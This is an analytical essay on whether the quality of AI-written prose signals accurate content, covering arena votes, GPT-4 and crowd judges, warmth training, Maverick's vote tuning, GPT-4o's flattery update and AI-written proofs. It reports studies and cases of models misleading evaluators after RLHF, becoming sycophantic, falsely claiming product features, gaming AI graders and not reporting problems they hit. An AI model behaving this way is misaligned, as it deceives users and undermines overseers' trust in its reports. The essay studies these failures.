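GPT-4 judged answers considerably better when asked about accuracy alone. Its overall verdicts had put answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, but its accuracy ratings put the short correct answers 165 points ahead. It also stopped ranking answers with bad grammar below answers with major errors.

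Asking about accuracy separately didn't help the crowd workers. They gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955, a difference at which the correct answer would win 51% of comparisons. Wu and Aji headed their discussion of this result "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" Even when a question directs people's attention to the facts, they can't check an answer against a fact that they don't know and don't look up.

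Marking language separately didn't fully isolate it from accuracy, either. When GPT-4 was asked only about language, it rated the correct answers at 1,415 and those with major factual errors at 995, although neither version had deliberate language mistakes. The experts' ratings differed by 99 points. Judges were supposed to count coherence as part of language, so advice to drink ten cups of coffee for stress might fairly lose a few marks. But some of the gap probably arose because the factual errors lowered the judges' opinion of the prose.

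### Can many careless votes add up to a good ranking?

Surge AI says voters on Arena also fail to check facts. Surge sells human evaluation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting a site that relies on volunteers. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of those, the voter chose an answer with the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has an area of 117.

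Surge's reviewers and the voters disagreed about half the time, as they would have if both had chosen at random. Taken at face value, the votes contained no information about what the reviewers valued. What this result shows depends on how representative the 500 votes were and whether the reviewers were right. Questions of taste may have no right answer, and even professional copy-editors agreed little better than chance about which texts were slop.

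A ranking can also be much more reliable than the individual votes behind it. If each voter picks the better model's answer 55% of the time, a single vote is very weak evidence of which model is better, but the better model will win a majority of 1,000 votes more than 99% of the time. This works only if the voters' mistakes tend to cancel out. If most voters are biased towards longer answers, extra votes only measure that bias more precisely, which is why arenas introduced style control.

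### Training for approval

A model trained to win people's approval may learn to make errors they don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this with reading questions and programming problems. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of preference tuning that uses a reward model.) The researchers concluded that training on an imperfect reward taught the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

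To test whether the reward was the cause, the researchers trained models again with a perfect reward, given only when an answer was correct or a program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training didn't reward good explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure.

The evaluators' doubts about those answers were a poor guide to accuracy, but they weren't unreasonable. Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right has to check it or risk relying on a mistake, and a better explanation would have spared them that choice. Training on correctness alone made the answers more accurate but didn't make it easier for readers to tell whether they were right.

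### Training for warmth

Developers sometimes train a model to sound friendlier, assuming that this won't affect its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote each reply in a warmer style while trying to keep its content, and trained the models further on the rewritten conversations. Then they asked the original and warm versions questions with verifiable answers, on subjects such as medicine, trivia and conspiracy theories.

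On average, the warm versions were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often. The gap grew to 11 points when the question included a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to about 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is well above the average for plain questions.

Other explanations fit the results less well. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training alone doesn't explain the errors. Simply telling a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

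The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who checked only those scores would usually have missed the damage. The warm models apparently retained most of their knowledge but were less likely to contradict users.

This gives critics of false warmth some support, since training for the tone they dislike also made answers less accurate. But the tone would still be a weak sign of a wrong answer. Suppose an original model gets 15% of questions wrong, its warm version gets 22.4% wrong, and a reader sees equal numbers of answers from each. Warm answers would make up 60% of the wrong answers and 48% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. This ratio applies only to two versions of the same model, and a warm answer from a strong model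 may be far more reliable than a cold one from a weak model.

It is also unclear which part of warmth makes models less reliable. The instructions told models to offer empathy, reassurance and validation, to use "we", and to write informally, as if to a close friend. Validating someone's feelings is close to validating their beliefs, whereas using contractions probably isn't. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) discusses the same instructions and disputes that empathy is to blame. The journal version of the warmth study is also more cautious than the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), replacing "makes" with "can". Neither version measured whether people liked the warm models more, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would accept lower reliability in exchange for warmth.

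### Two models tuned to please

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of a model tuned for votes. In April 2025, an experimental version entered the arena in second place. The version Meta had released for download entered days later in 32nd place.

According to Surge AI, when someone asked the experimental version what time it was, it replied with several bulleted options, with bold text and emoji, and never answered the question. A chatbot without access to a clock can't give the time, but it can say so in one sentence. Plenty of voters evidently liked this conspicuous style or at least put up with it.

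The two versions shared a name and an underlying design, so tuning probably explains most of the 30-place gap. The gap shows how far a developer can raise a model's popularity without releasing a better model. But both ranks come from votes, so they don't show that the popular version made more factual errors than the plain one.

An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering, released on 25 April 2025, did more obvious harm. Users posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas and endorsed reckless decisions, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI, the update had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results. It had also added a reward based on users'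 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

In this case, people's dislike of the style did point to a fault in the content. A model that calls every plan brilliant gives false information about the bad ones. The testers noticed something that the measurements had missed, although they described it only as "slightly off", without saying what was wrong or how serious it was. The trial measured whether people liked individual answers, but the complaints came from people who had seen the model give the same praise to one idea after another. OpenAI said afterwards that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

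### GPT-5.2 and the opposite mistake

Within a year, OpenAI had the reverse problem with GPT-5.2, whose clumsy prose Altman blamed on the company's focus on reasoning and code. A program can check whether code runs but not whether a paragraph is pleasant to read, so a team that concentrates on automatically scored tasks may not notice its model's prose getting worse.

Someone who judged GPT-5.2 by its prose would have underrated its programming ability, but would have been right to choose another model for writing letters, where the quality of the result depends mostly on the prose.

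### What did people dislike about GPT-6.2 Astra?

Many bad reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra appeared within 12 hours of its launch, according to *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (2026), a hands-on test by the Chinese technology site ifanr. The developer known as Theo called the model the worst OpenAI had ever made, and the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable. Even the harshest critics admitted that it was excellent at 3D modelling and spatial reasoning, and very cheap for what it could do.

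The table shows how much of this concerns prose by sorting the complaints reported by ifanr, by Mowshowitz, and in Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| Complaint | Reported by | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Its writing has got worse | ifanr | Prose |
| Its answers are too terse | ifanr | Prose |
| Its summaries are needlessly hard to understand | Keverenge | Prose |
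| It misjudges what the user wanted | Mowshowitz | Instructions |
| It drifts beyond the task | Mowshowitz | Instructions |
| It stops before the work is finished | ifanr, Keverenge | Carrying out the work |
| It gets caught in unproductive loops | Keverenge | Carrying out the work |
| It doesn't report problems it runs into | ifanr | Carrying out the work |

Three of the eight complaints are about prose, two are about misread instructions, and three are about how Astra carries out a task. The table lists kinds of complaint and doesn't show how many people made each one. But most of them describe problems with what Astra does, which better prose wouldn't fix. In one case Keverenge mentions, days of attempted improvements reportedly left a coding project performing worse.

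The complaints about prose are also partly about whether it tells readers what they need to know. ifanr asked Astra for an interactive pop-up book that a player could walk through, and Astra made one. According to the accompanying notes, the test environment could use only "SwiftShader" rendering, and a DNS fault had interrupted the online preview. A programmer might want to know both, but someone who had asked for a little game on a whim wouldn't know whether anything was wrong. That person needed to know whether the game worked, and a warmer tone or fewer clichés would not have made that clear.

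The complaint about terseness is the opposite of the usual one about padding, and some of it may come from users' own instructions. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that OpenAI's guide describes the model as more concise by default and suggests revisiting prompts that ask for concision. A company that wrote such a prompt to restrain a wordier model might now get answers with too little in them. OpenAI also has a reason to want short outputs. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens, which lowers the cost of each task but can leave the reader with more to work out.

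Some early reviewers may have tested an earlier version of the model. Keverenge reports that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, which some reviewers had missed. He also accepted that the model's creative taste and ease of use still needed work. The late changes can't explain all the criticism, since Mowshowitz still described the feedback as mostly negative nine days after launch.

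Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. If so, benchmarks that use AI graders could overstate its usefulness for the same reason that votes overstated Maverick's. On one AI-graded set of professional tasks, Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best, because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz finds the model "pretty misaligned" in use and takes the result as a sign that these measures need improvement. Astra also scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%, and flattering a grader is a less likely explanation for that result.

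The earlier GPT-6 Astra had drawn similar complaints. In *Astra for Coding* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher calls it "absolutely impressive" but says he doesn't know how to use it for real software engineering. He had it develop a new version of the Python programming language with almost no supervision. After 35 hours and about four billion tokens, it had produced a lot of code but nothing of value. But it also helped him reverse-engineer his robot vacuum cleaner, which he found very impressive.

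Ronacher suspects that training rewarded the model for completing long tasks and hardly penalised it for writing bad code along the way. His guess, made from outside the company, resembles Altman's explanation for GPT-5.2, because in both accounts the model became good at what its training measured and people noticed what the training had left out.

### How typical are these cases?

A model can therefore be more or less popular than its capability would suggest. Voters liked a version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for them, and users disliked an Astra model that matched the best one available. But these cases became famous because of this mismatch, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

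In the French arena votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, the unadjusted ranking of 38 models had a correlation of about 0.72 with an index of capability that combines many benchmarks. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, then in a random pair of those models, the one voters preferred would also score higher on the index about three times out of four. That is much better than chance, but the votes are most likely to mislead when the two models are close.

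Even that figure applies only to first impressions, because most arena votes follow a short exchange. GPT-4o's flattery became an obvious problem once people had seen a lot of it, and many of the complaints about Astra came from people who had given it hours or days of work. Someone who has used a model for a week has seen many more answers than someone casting a single vote, and has had time to discover which of them were wrong.

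## Is poor prose a sign of poor thinking?

Someone reading a single answer on an unfamiliar subject has little to judge it by except the prose. George Orwell and Paul Graham both argued that bad writing and bad thinking tend to go together, which would make the prose a useful guide. But their arguments depend on facts about how people write that may not hold for a language model.

### The argument from Orwell and Graham

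Orwell (1946), in *Politics and the English Language*, objected most to stale imagery and lack of precision. He thought that ready-made phrases let writers avoid deciding what they mean, and can "even think your thoughts for you". He also argued that foolish thoughts make language worse, which in turn makes foolish thoughts easier to have. He took it as certain that someone who writes that the Fascist octopus has sung its swan song hasn't pictured either animal and so isn't really thinking. He didn't care about correct grammar or a "good prose style", so long as the meaning was clear.

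Graham (2025), an essayist and investor, argues in "Good Writing" that fixing a sentence could also fix an idea. He compares revision to shaking a bin of objects. The shakes are arbitrary, but gravity keeps the objects from packing more loosely, so they settle closer together. He reasons that a writer reworking an awkward passage would likewise never accept a less true version, so any change to the ideas improves them. He adds that smooth prose makes mistakes easier to notice when the writer rereads, which he does 50 or 100 times for some parts of an essay.

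Graham admits that a skilled liar can write beautifully, so he claims only that good prose is likely to be internally consistent, which leads to truth if the writer is honest. But he thinks we can usually infer from clumsy writing that the ideas are wrong too. Many critics of AI prose make the same inference.

If Graham is right, clumsy prose is much more common when the ideas are wrong than when they are right. But he relies on his own experience of writing and gives no counts to show how much more common it is. Orwell allows at least one exception, a political pamphlet whose author "knows more or less what he wants to say" despite his stale phrases.

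### Does a model think by writing its answer?

Graham exempts writing that reports ideas developed elsewhere. Someone who runs an experiment and then writes it up may write badly about good ideas, because the ideas are mostly in the experiment. He says the same of textbooks, whose authors describe other people's ideas.

A reasoning model's final answer often resembles a report on finished work, because the model writes it after working through the problem. Willison (2026) describes an example from August 2026, when OpenAI published a paper with solutions to ten mathematical problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. It also released a separate document in which the model used its unpublished reasoning to reconstruct how each proof was developed. Because the paper reported work done in that earlier reasoning, clumsy sentences in it are weak evidence of flaws in the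 proofs.

The exemption is less convincing for other requests. If a model replies at once, its answer is the only reasoning it writes out, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. Even after separate reasoning, the model has to choose what to include and how much weight to give it. Those choices make up most of an essay, or of advice about whether to take a job abroad. In a proof or a calculation, the model may have settled the important questions before it starts the final text.

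Graham's mechanism also depends on revision. A model generates its answer once, from beginning to end, unless somebody has set it up to redraft. Clumsy prose may therefore show only that nobody revised the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### What happened when polish became cheap

Writing fluent prose used to take time and skill, so fluency gave readers some indication of the care behind the work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still holds for research papers. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. To infer which authors had used AI, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then looked for later abstracts whose mix of words was closer to the rewritten versions than to the originals.

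Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, so that longer sentences and longer words counted as more complex. This is very different from Orwell's standard for good writing. He translated a verse of Ecclesiastes, about the race not being to the swift, into jargon about "success or failure in competitive activities". By his counts, the verse has 49 words and 60 syllables, and the parody has 38 words and 90 syllables. With one sentence each, the standard formula gives the verse a Flesch score of about 54 and the parody about −32. Lower scores mean harder reading, so the reversed score would rate the parody as far more complex.

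Among papers with no sign of AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to have been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among papers with signs of AI help, those with more complex prose were less likely to have been published. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, and when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

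Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. That is plausible, but reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked papers down for it, so the prose itself may have caused some of the low scores. Publication is also a rough measure of quality, especially for papers posted a few months before the data ended. It is safer to conclude that readers can no longer take elaborate prose as a sign of good research.

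Judging research by its prose wasn't always fair, either. On the biology site bioRxiv, adopting AI was associated with an 89% rise in output for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. A likely reason is that writing in English had been holding the first group back. If so, readers who judged research by its English had partly been judging whether the author was a native speaker.

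Job applications show a similar loss of information. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Before language models became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised the worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

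In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site after it introduced a button that writes the proposal. The correlation between how well a proposal was tailored to the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It fell even for proposals written without the button, because employers couldn't tell which ones had used it. Employers also began to give more weight to workers' past records. But workers who spent longer editing the AI draft received more offers, so human effort may still have made a visible difference.

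Losing the signal might lead employers to hire the wrong people. In a simulation by Galdin and Silbert where proposals carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs workers completed, but they had only about five months of data after the launch.

These results also weaken the critics' inference from bad prose to poor thinking. If tailoring a proposal well no longer predicts whether a worker will finish the job, a generic proposal is no longer a sign that they won't. For a language model, good prose was never a sign of effort, because a graceful sentence takes no more computing than a clumsy one of the same length.

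### Proofs that are correct and almost unreadable

Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, however the proof reads. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

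One AI-written paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast programs can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, quoted her on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, calling the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The citations were often irrelevant, and she had to ask another model, Astra, what one central component did. Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. She also found that the proof introduced a bizarre new code, and thought there was a lot to learn from it.

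She objects to irrelevance and poor organisation as well as word choice. The theorem is proved, even though one might expect the first two faults to reveal confused thinking. Lean checks only the formal proof, so some sentences in the paper could still be wrong or fail to match it.

Other mathematicians had similar trouble. Melissa Lee of Monash University, in a passage posted by theHigherGeometer (2026), describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The passage doesn't name the problem, so the solution he read may not have been among those with a Lean proof. But opinions of the ideas could be much more favourable. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his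 own in "deeply creative solutions" to two unrelated problems.

The formal proofs are clumsy too. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) compares OpenAI's Lean proofs with those in Mathlib, the standard library of checked mathematics, by measuring how much shorter each proof could be without repetition. OpenAI's proofs contained two to four times as much avoidable repetition. Most of the difference came from their greater length and heavier use of automatic proof tools, but among proofs that used no such tools, OpenAI's still had 1.5 times as much. These proofs could all be correct, but a mathematician might still find them irritating to read.

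People write unreadable proofs too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 decoding Johan Håstad's handwritten manuscript of a result that became famous. He gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in his field. The theorem became much easier to follow only when Irit Dinur found a different proof. These cases fit Graham's exemption, since the authors had worked out their ideas before writing them up.

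Fortnow also asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof, and got one. He thinks Claude may be worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems but is better at writing them up. If so, anyone who ranked the two models by their prose would pick the one that is worse at proving theorems. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), his colleague Bill Gasarch asks why OpenAI didn't get Claude to write the papers.

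Training that improves a model's reasoning may even make its prose harder to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald found that recent models rely more than people do on grammatical constructions known to slow readers down, according to *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (The Physics arXiv Blog, 2026). They attribute this to training for mathematics, code and reasoning, which rewards dense text whether or not a person can follow it. If they are right, hard-to-read prose could sometimes be a sign of a stronger model.

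These cases refute the idea that badly written work is nearly always wrong, but they don't show how much more common bad prose is, if at all, in wrong work than in correct work. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company released papers on the ones where it had results. To measure the difference, someone would have to compare those papers with the failed attempts, which may read just as badly.

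### Is an unreadable proof still good mathematics?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton would reject this test. Their paper *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) returns to an argument they made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that a proof is the product of a social process. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading the proof, criticising it, and using it in their own work. On this view, a proof that nobody can understand has failed as mathematics, and releasing hundreds of them at once, which DeMillo and Lipton call "industrial pollution", uses up the limited attention that the process needs.

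Benjamin Friedman takes a milder position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards this as an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Fortnow's story about Håstad's manuscript supports this distinction. Fortnow had checked every step of the proof, but when he began presenting it to his adviser, who stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, he writes that he "had nothing".

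Understanding also has practical value. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in these papers could use them to do new things, some useful outside mathematics. So DeMillo and Lipton have a strong case that bad writing makes a proof less useful. But a proof that is hard to understand can still be correct, and a better write-up, such as the one Fortnow got from Claude, can remove much of the problem.

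### Empty wording and indifference to truth

Graham's comparison with the shaken bin also needs something that acts like gravity. An honest human writer refuses to accept a false sentence just because it sounds better, but a model trained to please people may have no equivalent constraint.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied what such training does to a model's claims. They take "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They looked for four kinds:

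- Empty rhetoric is flowery language that adds nothing, such as praise for a red car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help".
- Paltering is misleading people with true statements, such as mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

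In their main experiment, a model with some information about the products helped a shopper who could see only the prices. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after preference tuning that rewarded immediate satisfaction. When the model's information showed that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before the tuning and 67.9% of the time after. When the information didn't cover the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

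The model hadn't simply become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated how likely it thought each claim was by asking multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and what it claims|

An index of 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly, or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285, so the fault was more in how loosely the model's claims followed its beliefs than in what it knew. Orwell expected something similar of politicians, and called insincerity the great enemy of clear language.

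The table shows how much more common each kind became in the shopping test and how its presence affected a score for the outcome of the shopper's decision. A negative number means a worse outcome.

| Kind | Rise after training | Effect on decisions before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
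| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Empty rhetoric, which is closest to what critics of AI prose complain about, did not measurably harm the shoppers' decisions. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, did the most harm after training, and a sentence that palters can be short, plain and specific. A shopper who distrusted only flowery answers would have missed the most damaging ones. Fluent errors pose the same problem for readers who don't know the facts.

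However, all four kinds became more common together. Someone who noticed that a new version of the assistant was more flowery would have had some reason to suspect that it was also less truthful. The rises were much smaller in two other tests, at about 4% to 10%, so floweriness may be only a weak sign of untruthfulness elsewhere.

A language model did the labelling. It matched the majority view of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. The trained models were also small and are now old. The experiment shows that training for approval can make a model's claims differ from its beliefs, but not how often this happens in current chatbots.

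When Liang and colleagues told several commercial and open models to reason before answering, the models produced more empty rhetoric and more paltering, which is misleading people with statements that are technically true. In GPT-4o mini, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. So empty prose from a reasoning model doesn't necessarily mean that it answered without reasoning first.

### Which faults still carry information

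Readers can learn almost nothing about the thinking behind an answer from a model's favourite words and punctuation. Training can make a model use "delve" or "rather than" habitually on any subject, and there is no good reason to expect either more often in wrong answers than in right ones. The same is true of em dashes, and of groups of three unless the writer invented the third item to complete the group.

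Contradictions are the most reliable warning sign. If an answer gives a deadline as 1 March in one paragraph and 1 April in another, at least one date is wrong, no matter who wrote it or how well it reads. This also fits what remains of Graham's argument, which is only that good writing tends to be consistent.

Vagueness matters when it replaces something the reader needs. "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases" leaves out which studies, results and cases. The model may lack these details, or training may have taught it to omit them. Either way, the answer is worse without them, even if the model itself is no worse.

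Irrelevant material can mean that a model misunderstood the question, especially in a short answer to a simple request. The Unique Games paper shows that it is weaker evidence of misunderstanding in a long report of work done elsewhere, because the model may have solved the problem and then explained it badly.

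## How can an objection to style be separated from an objection to content?

A critic who dislikes an answer may not know whether they object to its wording or its claims. One way to find out is to rewrite the answer with the same claims in different words and see whether the critic still objects.

### Change the wording and keep the claims

A rewrite changes the style directly, unlike a statistical adjustment of votes. The critic shouldn't know who wrote either version or which came first, because labels alone can change people's judgments.

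Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review*, used this method to test AI reviewers. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning conference submissions twice, once more confidently and once more cautiously, with instructions not to change the evidence or the scope of the claims. Six AI models then reviewed the versions one at a time. All six scored the confident version higher more often than they scored the cautious one higher, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

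The researchers also made grammatical versions that differed in vocabulary, some with the wider range typical of native speakers' academic English and others with the narrower range typical of non-native speakers'. This difference hardly affected the scores. Three of the reviewers, when told to give substantial weight to style, favoured the native-like versions by a factor of two to seven, so the difference was large enough to notice.

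The result for confidence is harder to interpret because a hedge can be part of a claim. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, so they may have claimed less, and a reviewer could reasonably score them lower. One of the checks that the content had survived compared embeddings, and the cautious versions scored 0.998 out of 1. But a score that barely changes with nine times as many hedges can't show that the papers still made the same claims. The vocabulary test is the better test of style alone, and the reviewers did well on it.

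Rewriting also changes things that nobody asked to change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else it was changing. To correct for this, they compared two successive rewrites, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, so that both texts had had the same tidying. Suppose a hedged answer scores 5.0, a version without hedges scores 6.2, and a version with the hedges put back scores 5.8. Comparing the first two suggests that removing the hedges raises the score by 1.2 points. Comparing the two rewrites suggests that it raises the score by 0.4 and that the other 0.8 came from the tidying. This method works only if the incidental changes are similar whether hedges are being removed or restored, and have the same effect on the score with or without the hedges.

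### Check the claims without the prose

Someone can judge content alone by turning a model's answer into a list of claims and giving a checker only the list. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, set three requirements for such a list. Every claim has to follow from the text, the list has to cover everything checkable in the text, and each claim needs enough context for the checker to reach the right verdict. In one of their examples, John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim is listed only as "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker might find that he opposes them in healthcare and wrongly mark the claim false.

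People can learn to agree about what a text claims. Three annotators, one of them an author of the study, labelled whether each of 6,490 sentences from AI answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, which was far higher than the copy-editors' agreement about slop.

Some sentences are too ambiguous to check. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Metropolitansky and Larson's software sets such a sentence aside if the context doesn't settle the meaning. A critic who calls such a sentence badly written is right, and its ambiguity also prevents anyone from checking the content.

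A list of claims can also miss what connects them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had a model retell summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a misleading order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy before she leaves him and goes out with John, but the reordered version implies that the outing provoked the violence. FactScore, a program that checks claims one by one, did no better than guessing at telling true versions from misleading ones. The best of the existing methods they tested, which had GPT-4o mini read the whole text, ranked a true version above a misleading one about 64% of the time. These models are old, but a list of claims should still include the order of events and what caused what.

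### Ask what would change the critic's mind

A critic who says "cut the first sentence" is objecting to style, and one who says "tell me where that figure comes from" is objecting to content. If the critic says that nothing would help because a machine wrote the text, the objection is to the author. "Be more specific" could be a request for a livelier word or a missing number, and asking the critic for an example can show which.

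It's best to ask critics what would satisfy them before showing them a rewrite, so that they can't change the complaint to fit it. But people don't always know what they will like, so critics should then see the rewrite too. If it satisfies them, the objection was to style. If it doesn't, the content may be at fault or the rewrite may be bad, and a second attempt will help show which.

### A worked example

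A gardener in Britain has a bare plot measuring 8 metres by 5 and a packet of grass seed that recommends 50 grams per square metre. The gardener asks a chatbot how much seed to buy and when to sow it. This invented answer contains one factual error:

> Starting a new lawn is an exciting journey, and choosing the right amount of seed is a crucial first step. The amount you need can depend on a range of factors, and every garden is different. That said, for a plot of 40 square metres at 50 grams per square metre, you would generally be looking at somewhere in the region of 1 kilogram of seed. It may also be worth buying a little extra, as birds might eat some of it. Here's to a lush, vibrant lawn!

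A rewrite that keeps the wrong figure needs only 26 words:

> For 40 square metres at 50 grams per square metre, you need about 1 kilogram of seed. It's worth buying a little extra, as birds might eat some.

The table shows what happens to five complaints about the original.

| Complaint | What it concerns | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "The opening gushes." | Style | Gone |
| "It takes too long to reach the answer." | Style | Gone |
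| "It hedges everything." | Mostly style | Gone |
| "The amount is wrong." | Content | Remains |
| "It doesn't say when to sow." | Function | Remains |

The rewrite keeps "might" in the sentence about birds because without it the gardener would expect to lose seed for certain. The multiplication was never in doubt, so "generally" and "somewhere in the region of" gave the gardener no information. Removing them, however, makes the wrong figure sound more certain.

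A checker with only the list of claims would find the error, since 40 times 50 grams is 2 kilograms. The checker would also have to see the gardener's question to notice the missing sowing time, because the list doesn't include omissions.

Changing the figure to 2 kilograms and adding "sow in mid-spring or early autumn" would repair the content of either version. That makes four versions, which four groups of readers could rate without knowing about the others. Suppose the average ratings out of 10 were these:

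| | Padded | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount, no sowing time | 3 | 4 |
| Right amount and sowing time | 6 | 9 |

Plain wording adds one point to the bad advice and three to the good advice, so no single number describes the effect of style. Rating style and accuracy separately wouldn't solve this, because errors can also lower people's opinion of the language, as Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors suggested.

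Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, studied why American school students from better-off families scored 0.67 points higher than others on persuasive essays marked from 1 to 6. A language model rewrote each essay in several styles while keeping its arguments. Software trained on human marks then predicted a score for each version, but no human marked the rewrites. They attribute 69% of the gap (about 0.46 points) to content, 26% (0.17) to style and 5% (0.03) to differences in scoring. To divide the gap this way, they had to assume that style adds the same amount whatever the content. The division isn't exact if good arguments gain more from polish than weak ones do, as in the lawn example.

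### What editing can repair

Professional writers' edits show how much of their objection to AI prose is to its wording. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 writers with training in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, even though the prompts included instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The most common reasons were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), needless explanation (18%) and clichés (17%).

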